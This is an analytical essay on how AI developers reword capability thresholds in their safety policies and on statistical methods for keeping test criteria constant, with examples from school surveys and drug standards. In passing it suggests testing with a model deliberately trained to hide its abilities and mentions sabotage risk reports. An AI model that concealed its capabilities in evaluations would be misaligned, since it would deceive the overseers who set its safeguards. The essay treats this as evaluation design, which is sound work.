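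Changing "ten attempts at every task" to "up to ten attempts at every task" in the hypothetical cyber standard needs the same approval as raising the trigger, even though it looks like a matter of style. Model B solves 55 tasks with ten attempts and 41 with one. Under the new wording, it could be tested with only one attempt per task and so not trigger stronger safeguards.

Developers may object that this rule would make almost every change substantive and overwhelm the Board. It would certainly produce more substantive changes than developers now acknowledge. The burden is manageable if the developer matches the approval to the change:

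- The employee who maintains the standard can approve an edit that changes no case, and should record it.
- The Board should approve any substantive change to the harm, threshold, elicitation, scoring or response, wherever the developer keeps the text. It should see the cases that would come out differently.
- For test suites, the Board should approve in advance the conditions that a replacement must meet. A safety officer with no responsibility for the release can then approve individual replacements, but must refer one to the Board if it would change the verdict on any past model.

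This arrangement would have covered Anthropic's task substitution in 2024 without making the Board study each task. It also lets directors assess a change without technical expertise. They may not know whether a new cyber task is well designed, but they can ask why a model that needed stronger safeguards last month would not need them now.

The rule's weakness is that a developer can test only the cases it thinks of. Anthropic learned of the ambiguity in version 3.0 from readers after publication, and version 3.1 took effect 37 days after version 3.0. A two-week comment period like NIST's might have revealed the ambiguity before the Board voted. The developer could adopt an urgent tightening at once, as USP does with Revision Bulletins, and invite comments afterwards.

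Developers can also publish the cases themselves, so that anyone who thinks a decision is too permissive can challenge it specifically. In the changelog for version 3.4, which was still current on 2 December 2026, Anthropic said that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI greatly accelerated progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant.

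## Rewording a capability threshold

That changelog entry accompanied Anthropic's third attempt in 2026 to define the point at which AI has begun to automate AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which is understandable because no company had needed to measure this before. But each attempt also changed which models would reach the threshold. Following the threshold from its origin and applying each wording to the same cases can show whether more or fewer models would reach it.

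### From self-replication to research

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, keep itself running and cope with obstacles without human help. If a model reached this threshold, Anthropic automatically had to apply stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would evaluate it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but no longer had to apply them.

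This change loosened the requirements. A model that could replicate itself but had no other dangerous ability would have needed stricter safeguards under the 2023 text, but only more testing under the 2024 text. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now believed these abilities did not call for the stricter safeguards at the levels it had first considered. The explanation is plausible, but the changelog cites no experiment or incident that changed the company's mind. A developer that adopts a provisional threshold could avoid this problem by stating at the start what evidence would lead it to drop the threshold.

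The same revision tightened the policy elsewhere by adding a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic added it because such models could cause advances too fast for the company to evaluate, and because they could be an early sign that AI would soon automate research in other fields.

In March 2025, Anthropic split the research threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic presented the update as clarifying which thresholds required safeguards beyond its current ones. The split did not change either definition, but it let the company set a different response for each level, so readers could not tell from the definitions alone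 whether the standard had become stricter.

By early 2026, models were close to the lower level. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company had therefore promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

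Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the entry-level threshold. Anthropic kept the main response to that threshold, reporting on sabotage, under a separate threshold for models with high-stakes opportunities to commit it. The only remaining research threshold was a successor to the upper level, so a model that could do all of the company's entry-level research without doubling the pace of progress would have crossed a research threshold on 10 February but not on 24 February.

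### What doubling means

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model reached the new threshold if the company judged that the model could double the pace of AI progress seen between 2018 and 2024. The arithmetic is not obvious, and *Version 3.1* (2026) added a footnote to explain it.

Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples the computing power it uses for training and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scaleup", equivalent to using nine times the computing power with the old algorithms. Two normal years give 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so doubling the rate of progress means reaching 81-fold in one year. Someone who took "double" to mean 18-fold would have set the threshold at only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

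If effective scale grows by a factor of G in a year, the pace relative to normal is log G ÷ log 9. A 27-fold increase is 1.5 times the normal pace, and an 81-fold increase is twice.

The footnote also distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling an input does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers mainly improve algorithms, while budgets and chip supplies largely determine computing power. By the policy's own numbers, if computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient to bring the total to 81, an improvement that would normally take three years.

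Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In that model, the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra, who works at METR, estimates that the necessary increase is four to nine times at the start, rising to perhaps ten times after several months because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

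In the same model, merely doubling productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.4. Algorithms would become about 4.7 times as efficient in a year, and total growth would be about 14-fold, only 1.2 times the normal pace. Giving labour more weight raises total growth, but even if experiments needed no computing power, doubling productivity would produce 27-fold growth, well short of 81-fold.

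Anthropic's decision in April to define the threshold by overall progress rather than productivity may soon have made a practical difference. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation generously assumes that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. If Kwa is right, Anthropic would have met the productivity version of the threshold by the end of June, less than three months after rejecting it.

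### Four cases under the 2026 wordings

The April revision did more than choose between two readings. It replaced the single test with two, either of which is enough:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

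The second test also has a new baseline. Progress between 2018 and 2024 is documented, and outsiders can estimate it. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be progressing today without AI, so someone has to model it, mostly from data that only Anthropic has.

In July, Anthropic kept the first test and changed the second in two places. Progress must now be double the rate expected without AI and double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, sustained over at least three generations of models. Continuing the trend must also seem "likely" to bring greater acceleration, whereas the April text required only that it could.

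The table applies each wording to four hypothetical cases. In all of them, effective scale grew 9-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The February wording has two columns because it could be read in two ways.

| Case | February, read as overall progress | February, read as productivity | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI doubles researchers' productivity, and growth rises from 9-fold to 14-fold a year | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met |
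| B. Growth would have slowed to 3-fold a year, but AI keeps it at 9-fold | Not met | Met | Probably met | Not met |
| C. Before AI helped much, growth ran at 27-fold a year for three model generations in 2025. It would now be 9-fold, but AI raises it to 81-fold | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| D. Models could replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost, but a shortage of computing power holds growth to 20-fold a year | Not met | Met | Met | Met |

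Anthropic settled Case B in July. In this case, the supply of computing power stops growing, leaving only a 3-fold yearly gain from algorithms. AI then doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, which raises the yearly gain to 9-fold. Progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but only as fast as it was before computing power stopped growing. The April wording probably covered this case, but under the July wording it does not meet the threshold, because 9-fold growth is no faster than what the company has already seen.

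Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI makes AI research faster and faster. If other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the overall trend may continue. This reasoning fits the threshold's purpose, but the slowdown may not last. If the supply of computing power in case B began tripling each year again, growth would jump from 9-fold to 27-fold without any improvement in the models. The developer would then want its safeguards already in place, but the July wording would not have required it to prepare them.

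Case C depends on the new comparison with the fastest past rate. Growth of 81-fold is twice the pace of 9-fold growth but only a third faster than 27-fold growth, so an early burst of progress raises the threshold for every later year. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a comparison of this kind. The rate without AI is an estimate, which a developer could adjust to put the ratio above or below two as it preferred, and an observed rate is harder to adjust. The July edit therefore made the threshold harder to reach and, in one respect, easier to audit.

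The July revision loosened the threshold, judging by outcomes. Cases B and C went from met to not met, and no case moved the other way. The April revision tightened the threshold in cases B and D compared with the first reading of February's text, but loosened it in case A compared with the second. Anthropic described the July change accurately. It said that it was revising the threshold and stated how it would decide case B.

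### The threshold in November 2026

The exact wording soon mattered. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

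In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review and Anthropic's report disagreed very little about the facts but differed over how to describe an estimate almost exactly at the cut-off.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not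 be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The news site Bot Mutiny summarised the findings in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', which would explain the gap.

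The choice of Anthropic models also affected the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Anthropic's policy refers only to "AI aggregate capabilities". It names no index and has no rule on whether unreleased models count.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That would satisfy the policy, which requires only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. But outsiders can't check the figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

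Cotra, who did not work on the study or see the redacted material, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That reading is reasonable, but the July wording makes it open to dispute. METR compared recent progress with the average over 19 months, but Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. The fastest stretch of any period is at least as fast as the average, so the policy's ratio could be lower than METR's. METR also thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If Anthropic counted some of that period as progress without significant help from AI, the baseline would rise further.

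Anthropic did not need to resolve these questions. In early November it said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had met the threshold. It based this finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on its observations of current models.

The finding therefore depended on the words "or expect", which Anthropic had added in April. If the test had covered only observed progress, the company could have kept reporting a figure just below two. An early-warning threshold should include expectations, because a developer needs time to prepare its safeguards. But the policy does not say how soon the doubling must come or how confident Anthropic must be. A company that expects a doubling in five years could declare the threshold met today or wait until the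 month before the doubling.

The policy also leaves open who bears the burden of proof, and shifting that burden can reverse the verdict in a close case even if the number in the threshold stays the same. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval that reached 2.8 could not have supported that case. Since February 2026, the research threshold has applied only once Anthropic determines that it has been reached, and the same evidence is too weak to establish that progress has doubled.

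### A more precise wording

A developer could close most of these gaps with one sentence, such as "We will treat this threshold as met unless we can show, with 95% confidence, that progress over the past year on the named index, including unreleased models, was less than double the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that we expect it to stay below double over the next year." An outsider with the same data could check most of this. Under this wording, Anthropic would have met the threshold on METR's main estimate, because the upper end of the interval is above two.

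The first of two sensible objections is that noisy data would trigger safeguards too early. If progress were really only 1.4 times as fast as before but the interval reached 2.2, the developer would have to act. That is a reason to collect better data or argue openly for a higher number, such as 2.5, but a poor reason to leave the required confidence unstated, because the developer could then choose it after seeing the result.

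The second objection is that any named index will become outdated, and developers may tune their models to it. METR's comparison across developers shows that this is a current concern. The standard should therefore name the index in a part of the text that the developer can update separately, with a rule for keeping any new index's scale consistent with the old one's. The baseline dates can remain fixed.

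A numerical threshold also can't capture everything that matters. METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, and a model could improve quickly on those while still choosing bad research questions. Anthropic's separate test of whether models could replace its whole research staff helps because it does not depend on an index. The July revision left that test unchanged, and a developer that rewrites the acceleration test should keep something like it.

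### The threshold for novel weapons

In May 2026, Anthropic revised another threshold, the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. Its predecessor, added in March 2025, covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Version 3.0 had already narrowed the scope to chemical and biological weapons before the May revision changed the definition.

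From February to May, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, create or obtain and deploy such weapons. The potential damage had to be "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier. Anthropic adds that the model must enable a well-resourced team to do the whole job without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, as it would otherwise need to. A footnote suggests there are hundreds of these specialists.

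The most important change is that a model must now be able to substitute for a specialist, not just help one. This loosened Anthropic's standard in one respect, because a model that made a specialist-led team much faster but could not take the specialist's place could have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one.

The revision also tightened the standard by covering weapons whose consequences could be "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19, so a model can now cross the threshold even if the potential harm is no greater than that of the pandemic. It is less clear whether the new description of the team tightens the standard. A team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes needs less help than a weaker team, which could make the threshold easier to reach, but Anthropic offered the earlier, moderately resourced team only as an example.

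On balance, the change probably loosened the threshold, because models are likely to give significant help well before they can replace a leading specialist. The new definition is clearer, though, and it measures a model's help against a fixed baseline. The changelog gives a brief reason for the change, "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes this change and the change to the research threshold in separate sections near the beginning, so readers at least see the new definitions before the findings that rely on them.

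Anthropic could have shown whether the revision had any immediate effect by publishing its verdict on each existing model under the old and new definitions. The verdicts alone would have revealed nothing dangerous about how it tested the models.

For comparison, Anthropic also renamed a threshold between April and July, from "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The new name emphasises the models rather than the situation, but the definition stayed the same, so the change was strictly a clarification and would not alter the outcome of any case.

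### Adding and removing levels

A developer can also change a threshold by altering the levels around it. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area of risk. In April 2025, the company removed Low and Medium because it had not used them in practice. The old framework let OpenAI deploy any model rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place, so removing the two levels did not loosen any deployment rule.

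The change left outsiders with less information. When OpenAI moved a model from Low to Medium, readers learned that its abilities were growing before it needed stronger safeguards. Now a model found to be below High could be anything from harmless to just short of the threshold. OpenAI can still describe the difference in its reports, but the framework no longer requires a rating that shows it.

Removing persuasion as a category loosened the framework. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could not have deployed a model that it still rated High for persuasion after safeguards. The 2025 version has no such rating, so even an extraordinarily persuasive model would not trigger a response for its persuasiveness. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it planned to address the issue through other policies, including its limits on political campaigning. This argument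 is about what the framework should cover and does not depend on how persuasive the models are, so a new study of persuasion would not by itself give OpenAI a reason to restore the category.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in April 2026, when it added "tracked" capability levels that models reach before its critical ones. This tightens the framework, though perhaps only modestly, because it gives the company a formal reason to pay attention to some models sooner without excusing any model that reaches a critical level. How much it tightens the framework depends on what Google does when a model reaches a tracked level. If Google only monitors the model more closely, the new tier works much like Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint, except that Anthropic's checkpoint replaced a trigger for safeguards and Google kept its existing triggers.

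Anthropic has considered doing something similar for automated research. In all three of its 2026 wordings, it says that it "may be sensible" to introduce earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. By July it had not done so, and it had already removed its only such threshold, for entry-level research. An earlier threshold, for example at 1.5 times the normal pace, would have made the argument over 1.97 less important, because some added safeguards would already have been in place when the estimate approached two.

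## Keeping the criterion constant when the test is replaced

To keep its acceptance criterion constant when it replaces its test suite, a developer must find the score on the new suite that matches the old cut-off. Medicine regulators and the organisers of school surveys have dealt with this problem for decades and have sometimes handled it badly.

### Converting a cut-off

The usual method begins with a bridging study, in which testers run the old and new tests on the same systems or on comparable groups. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) describes how the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of American schoolchildren, uses these studies. Because the testers use both procedures at the same time, they can attribute any difference in results beyond chance to the change in procedure.

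Linear equating then converts the scores. It treats an old score and a new score as equivalent if they lie the same number of standard deviations above or below the average:

new score = new mean + (new standard deviation ÷ old standard deviation) × (old score − old mean)

Suppose the hypothetical developer replaces its 100 cyber tasks with 100 harder ones. It runs both suites on the same models, with the same tools and ten attempts at every task. The models average 40 on the old suite, with a standard deviation of 12, and 25 on the new one, with a standard deviation of 10. The old trigger of 50 therefore becomes 25 + (10 ÷ 12) × (50 − 40), or about 33. Model A's old score of 46 becomes 30, but the developer still has to decide whether it can rely on a converted score.

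If the developer left the trigger at 50, a model would have to score 2.5 standard deviations above the new mean to reach it, which is equivalent to 70 on the old suite. The developer would have loosened its standard by 20 tasks without changing the written trigger. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one model in five would reach 50 on the old suite, but only one in 160 would on the new suite.

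Ordinary regression would let the developer choose between two triggers, and the developer should not have that choice. Suppose the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.6. If the developer predicts new scores from old ones, a model that scored 50 on the old suite has a predicted score of 30 on the new one. If it predicts old scores from new ones, a model needs 39 on the new suite for a predicted old score of 50. The same data could therefore justify a trigger of 30 or 39. Linear equating gives the same pairs of scores in both directions, so it avoids this problem.

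The formula is unreliable for scores far from the average. In this example, it would convert an old score of 5 into −4, which no model could get. It also fails if the developer waits until the old suite has saturated. If recent models averaged 92 on the old suite with a standard deviation of 2, and 60 on the new suite with a standard deviation of 10, the old trigger would become −150. A developer should therefore run its bridging study while some models still score below the trigger and others score above it.

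### Anchor items and item response theory

Sometimes no group of models can be run on both suites, perhaps because the developer has withdrawn the older models. Anchor items, which are tasks that appear in both suites, can then be used instead.

For example, last year's models solved 40% of the old suite and 50% of the anchors. This year's models solved 45% of the new suite and 70% of the anchors. The newer models did 20 points better on the same tasks, so they would probably have solved about 60% of the old suite. Since they solved only 45% of the new one, the new suite is about 15 points harder. Without the anchors, the developer might have concluded that its models had barely improved.

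This reasoning depends on the anchors being representative and secret. If leaked anchor answers accounted for 10 of the 20 points, the new suite would be only about 5 points harder. The developer would then lower its trigger too far and make the standard stricter than it intended. Anchors are especially vulnerable to leaks because they have been in use longest.

Item response theory uses the same link but estimates the difficulty of each task separately. In a common version, the probability that a model solves a task is

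1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

Suppose that a is 1 and that all the old tasks are equally difficult. A model at the old trigger solves half of them. If every new task is 0.7 points harder on the ability scale, the same model solves 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.7) of them, or about 33%. A model that solved 40 of the old tasks would solve 25 of the new ones. These results match the linear conversion, but the two methods give different results for very strong models. A model that solved 90 old tasks would solve 82 new ones under item response theory and 67 under the linear formula.

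Real tasks vary in difficulty, so statisticians estimate a and b for each one and use the anchors to put both suites on the same scale. The developer can then fix its threshold as a level of ability and calculate the matching score for any suite. This makes it much easier to replace a few tasks at a time. But estimating two numbers for each of 100 tasks requires results from many models, and a developer with only a dozen would get poor estimates.

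The method also requires a model's chance of solving a task to depend only on its ability. NCES, the federal statistics agency that oversees NAEP, calls this local independence and notes that it fails if the answer to a question depends on where the question appears in the test booklet. A failure of this kind caused NAEP serious trouble in 1986.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP's 1986 reading results showed that scores had fallen steeply since 1984 for 17-year-olds, fallen less for 9-year-olds, and risen slightly for 13-year-olds. The fall among the oldest students was too large to be credible. The Educational Testing Service, which ran the survey, delayed the results by more than five months while it looked for an explanation.

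In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected that changes to the test had contributed, but could not estimate the effect from their data.

Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported that a panel of 15 experts chaired by Haertel also blamed the changes. Students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had answered more background questions. One panel member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, argued instead that the fall was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics. Haertel replied that curricula do not change that fast.

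NAEP tested students again in 1988 to help settle the matter. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), the report from that retest, concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. According to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the report attributed the apparent fall mainly to asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

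Both explanations were plausible in 1986, and NAEP could have tested them immediately by giving some students that year's test under the 1984 conditions. Instead, the argument lasted more than two years, and NAEP never reported the 1986 reading results as part of its trend.

Florida had a similar problem two decades later. Buros, a testing organisation that reviewed the state's exams, concluded that the placement of anchor items was the most likely cause of an unusual change in third-grade results in 2006. AI testers usually run each task in a separate session, so task order may matter less. But if a model has less time or different tools when it repeats an anchor task, the two results are no longer comparable.

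NAEP also protects its trends with a separate test. When the Educational Testing Service redesigned the survey in the 1980s, it kept a smaller version, now known as the long-term trend assessment, running under the old procedures. The National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments Show Different Trends for 9- and 13-Year-Olds* (June 2026) reported that 9-year-olds had gained four points in both reading and mathematics since 2022, on questions that had largely stayed the same.

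A frozen test can become outdated. Haertel writes that the long-term test stayed virtually the same through the 1990s while its questions became increasingly outdated. In 2004, the governing board suspended the science part, mainly for that reason. Frozen tests are also easy to cut from a budget. K-12 Dive (2026) reported that the board cancelled the 2029 edition, and Alabama Public Radio's *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (2026) reported that students will not see the questions again until 2033.

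Still, an AI developer should probably copy the idea. It could keep 30 old tasks and run them on every new model in exactly the same way, alongside the current suite. This would be far cheaper than testing thousands of children. The frozen tasks would eventually saturate, but until then they would give the developer an independent check on its conversions.

### When a conversion fails

Most developers have too few models for a precise conversion. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a converted trigger is approximately

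S × √[(1 − r)(2 + (1 + r)z²) ÷ N]

where S is the standard deviation on the new suite, r is the correlation between the suites, z is the number of standard deviations between the old trigger and the old mean, and N is the number of models. With ten models and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is about 1.8 tasks, so the right trigger could plausibly lie anywhere from 30 to 37. With a correlation of 0.6, it could lie anywhere from 26 to 40. Halving the error requires four times as many models. By comparison, the US Education Department planned a national sample of 90,000 students for NAEP in 1990.

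A developer could add models from other companies or partly trained versions of its own. But ten versions of one model provide less information than ten unrelated models, because they tend to share strengths and weaknesses. The formula treats the versions as independent, so it would overstate the conversion's precision.

The arithmetic also produces an answer when the two tests measure different things. A developer could equate a hacking test with a chess test and get a new trigger to one decimal place. A low correlation between scores on the two tests is a useful warning, but a high one does not guarantee that the conversion works for every kind of model, since both scores may rise together because newer models are better at everything.

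The average difference between an old test and its replacement can mislead. When NAEP updated its long-term test in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures side by side. The average reading score for 9-year-olds was 219 under the old procedures and 216 under the new ones. But the score at the 90th percentile was only one point lower under the new procedures (263 instead of 264), and the score at the 10th percentile was seven points lower (162 instead of 169). One reason was that NAEP gave more help to students with disabilities under the new procedures and so excluded fewer of them. Adding three points to every new score would have been wrong at both ends of the scale. NAEP reported both sets of results for 2004 and started a new trend line.

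A developer can check for the same problem by calculating the conversion separately for different groups of models, such as its own and its rivals'. If the triggers differ by more than chance would explain, no single number will keep the criterion constant. The developer should then set a new threshold based on the harm it wants to prevent and ask its board to approve it as a substantive change.

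Differences in how testers run the two suites can also distort a conversion. USP warns makers of biological drugs that new instruments or reagent batches can shift the results of a potency test. The equivalent problem in AI is uneven elicitation. Suppose the developer saves money by using archived scores for the old suite, which average 40, but tests the same models on the new suite with today's better tools. Rerunning the old suite with those tools would have given an average of 46. The standard calls for the best tools available, so the proper trigger is 25 + (10 ÷ 12) × (50 − 46), or about 28. The archived scores would give 33, which is five tasks too lenient.

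Elicitation must also stay the same after the bridging study. If engineers spend weeks tuning their tools for the study and then test the next model in two days, its score will be too low to compare fairly with the trigger they have just set.

### How errors build up

A developer that replaces its test suite every year will soon be converting scores that it has already converted. The WHO faces the same problem whenever one of its reference standards runs out. WHO's *ECBS 2025* (2025) lists the papers for its expert committee in October 2025, which covered the sixth international standard, and so the fifth replacement, for factor IX, a protein that helps blood to clot.

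According to NIBSC, a British laboratory that supplies over 95% of the WHO's international standards, laboratories in several countries test a candidate replacement directly against the current standard, and the organisers combine their results into a consensus value. The WHO's expert committee then decides whether to adopt it. If an ampoule of the current standard contains 100 international units and the candidate is 5% more active, an ampoule of the new standard contains 105 units. The number on the ampoule changes to keep the unit constant, just as the hypothetical trigger changed from 50 to 33.

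Each comparison adds some error. Independent random errors partly cancel out, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of replacements, while a constant bias grows in direct proportion to that number. If each new test suite adds a random error of two tasks and a bias of one task, the total random error and the total bias are both about four tasks after four replacements. After 16 replacements, the random error is about eight tasks and the bias is 16.

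A small bias is therefore more dangerous in the long run than a larger random error, and a developer can introduce one without noticing. It might always round a converted trigger up to the next whole number, or choose the more lenient of two defensible methods each time. Gray, in a presentation on standards for blood clotting, recommends assigning values with several test methods to limit the bias of any one method. Similarly, a developer could choose a conversion method before seeing the scores and ask two teams to calculate the conversion independently.

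Caution can also create a bias. If the plausible range for a new trigger is 30 to 37, a developer may sensibly require safeguards from 30 upwards. But if it then treats 30 as the equivalent of the old 50 in its next conversion, the standard will tighten by about three more tasks with every replacement. The developer should carry forward the central estimate of 33 and apply the safety margin only when deciding whether a model needs safeguards.

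NIBSC says that no measurement uncertainty applies to a replacement standard, because the contents of the new ampoule define the unit. This convention is practical because manufacturers need an agreed value. But the assigned value then comes with no record of the errors in earlier comparisons, and NIBSC acknowledges that the unit is not formally traceable to the first standard. A developer should instead publish each converted trigger with its estimated error, including the error from every earlier conversion.

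Unlike ampoules, test suites are never used up, so a developer can compare a new suite with older ones. A realistic check is to compare each suite with the one two versions earlier. If converting the trigger directly gives 33 and converting it in two steps gives 38, at least one of the comparisons was wrong. Comparing every new suite with the original would be less practical. Recent models would solve nearly all of the original tasks and older models would solve almost none of the latest ones, so few models would give useful scores on both.

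### Heparin and a change of unit

Equating preserves whatever the old test accepted, including its mistakes. If a trigger of 50 was too lenient, its equivalent of 33 is just as lenient. Between 2007 and 2009, USP had to deal with a test that a deadly product had passed, and also changed the unit doctors used to measure doses.

Heparin is a blood thinner made mostly from pig intestines. Its molecules vary so much that regulators used to judge a batch mainly by how well it prevented clotting. According to *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019), regulators mistakenly assumed that a contaminated batch would be less potent and therefore fail.

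Someone then diluted heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheaper chemical relative that also prevents clotting. The adulterated batches passed the official tests, and patients suffered severe reactions. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious adverse events, while Devlin and colleagues put the death toll in North America at more than 100. BioCentury's *Analytics behind the times* (2009) blamed outdated technology and the lack of a systematic process for updating the tests.

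A bridging study that used only genuine heparin would not have exposed this problem, because two potency tests could have agreed on every genuine sample and still have passed the adulterated batches. The testers would have needed to include samples they had adulterated themselves. An AI developer should likewise include difficult cases in its bridging study, such as a model it has deliberately trained to hide its abilities. If that model scores below the trigger on both suites, their agreement is not reassuring.

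USP revised its heparin standard in three stages to strengthen quality control without interrupting the supply of a drug that hospitals needed (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016, *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis*). In 2008, it added two tests of whether a sample was heparin. Nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals the structure of molecules, could detect the adulterant at concentrations of about 0.5%. Capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules in an electric field, could detect it at about 1%.

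These additions openly tightened the criterion, because a batch could no longer pass on potency alone. USP later required more powerful magnetic resonance equipment, replaced electrophoresis with a more reproducible method, set limits on molecular size and adopted potency tests more specific to heparin. Devlin and colleagues caution that regulators designed the new screening mainly to find one adulterant, so a different one might still get through.

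The change of unit took effect on 1 October 2009. USP introduced a new reference standard and a new potency test, and matched its unit to the WHO's international unit. The new unit was about 10% less potent than the old one. But manufacturers still labelled their products in "USP Heparin Units", and the recommended doses stayed the same, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Question and Answers about Changes to the USP Heparin Monograph*.

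A dose of 5,000 new units was therefore equivalent to about 4,500 old ones. To get the full effect of 5,000 old units, a doctor had to give about 5,560 new ones.

Acceptance criteria that use the unit need converting too. *Oligosaccharide Chromatographic Techniques for Quantitation of Structural Process-Related Impurities in Heparin* gives USP's minimum potency as 180 units per milligram, which would be about 162 old units. A regulator that had required 180 old units and kept the same number after the unit changed would have loosened its standard by 10%.

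The FDA issued a public alert on the day of the change. According to PharmTech's *USP Issues New Quality Standards for Heparin*, the agency had asked manufacturers not to ship the new heparin until at least 8 October, so that hospitals had time to learn about it. In news coverage, Perrone (2009) warned in *FDA tells doctors new heparin formula less potent* that the change could lead to dosing errors. The Department of Veterans Affairs passed the alert on to its hospitals on 2 October in *Heparin and Change in USP Monograph* (2009).

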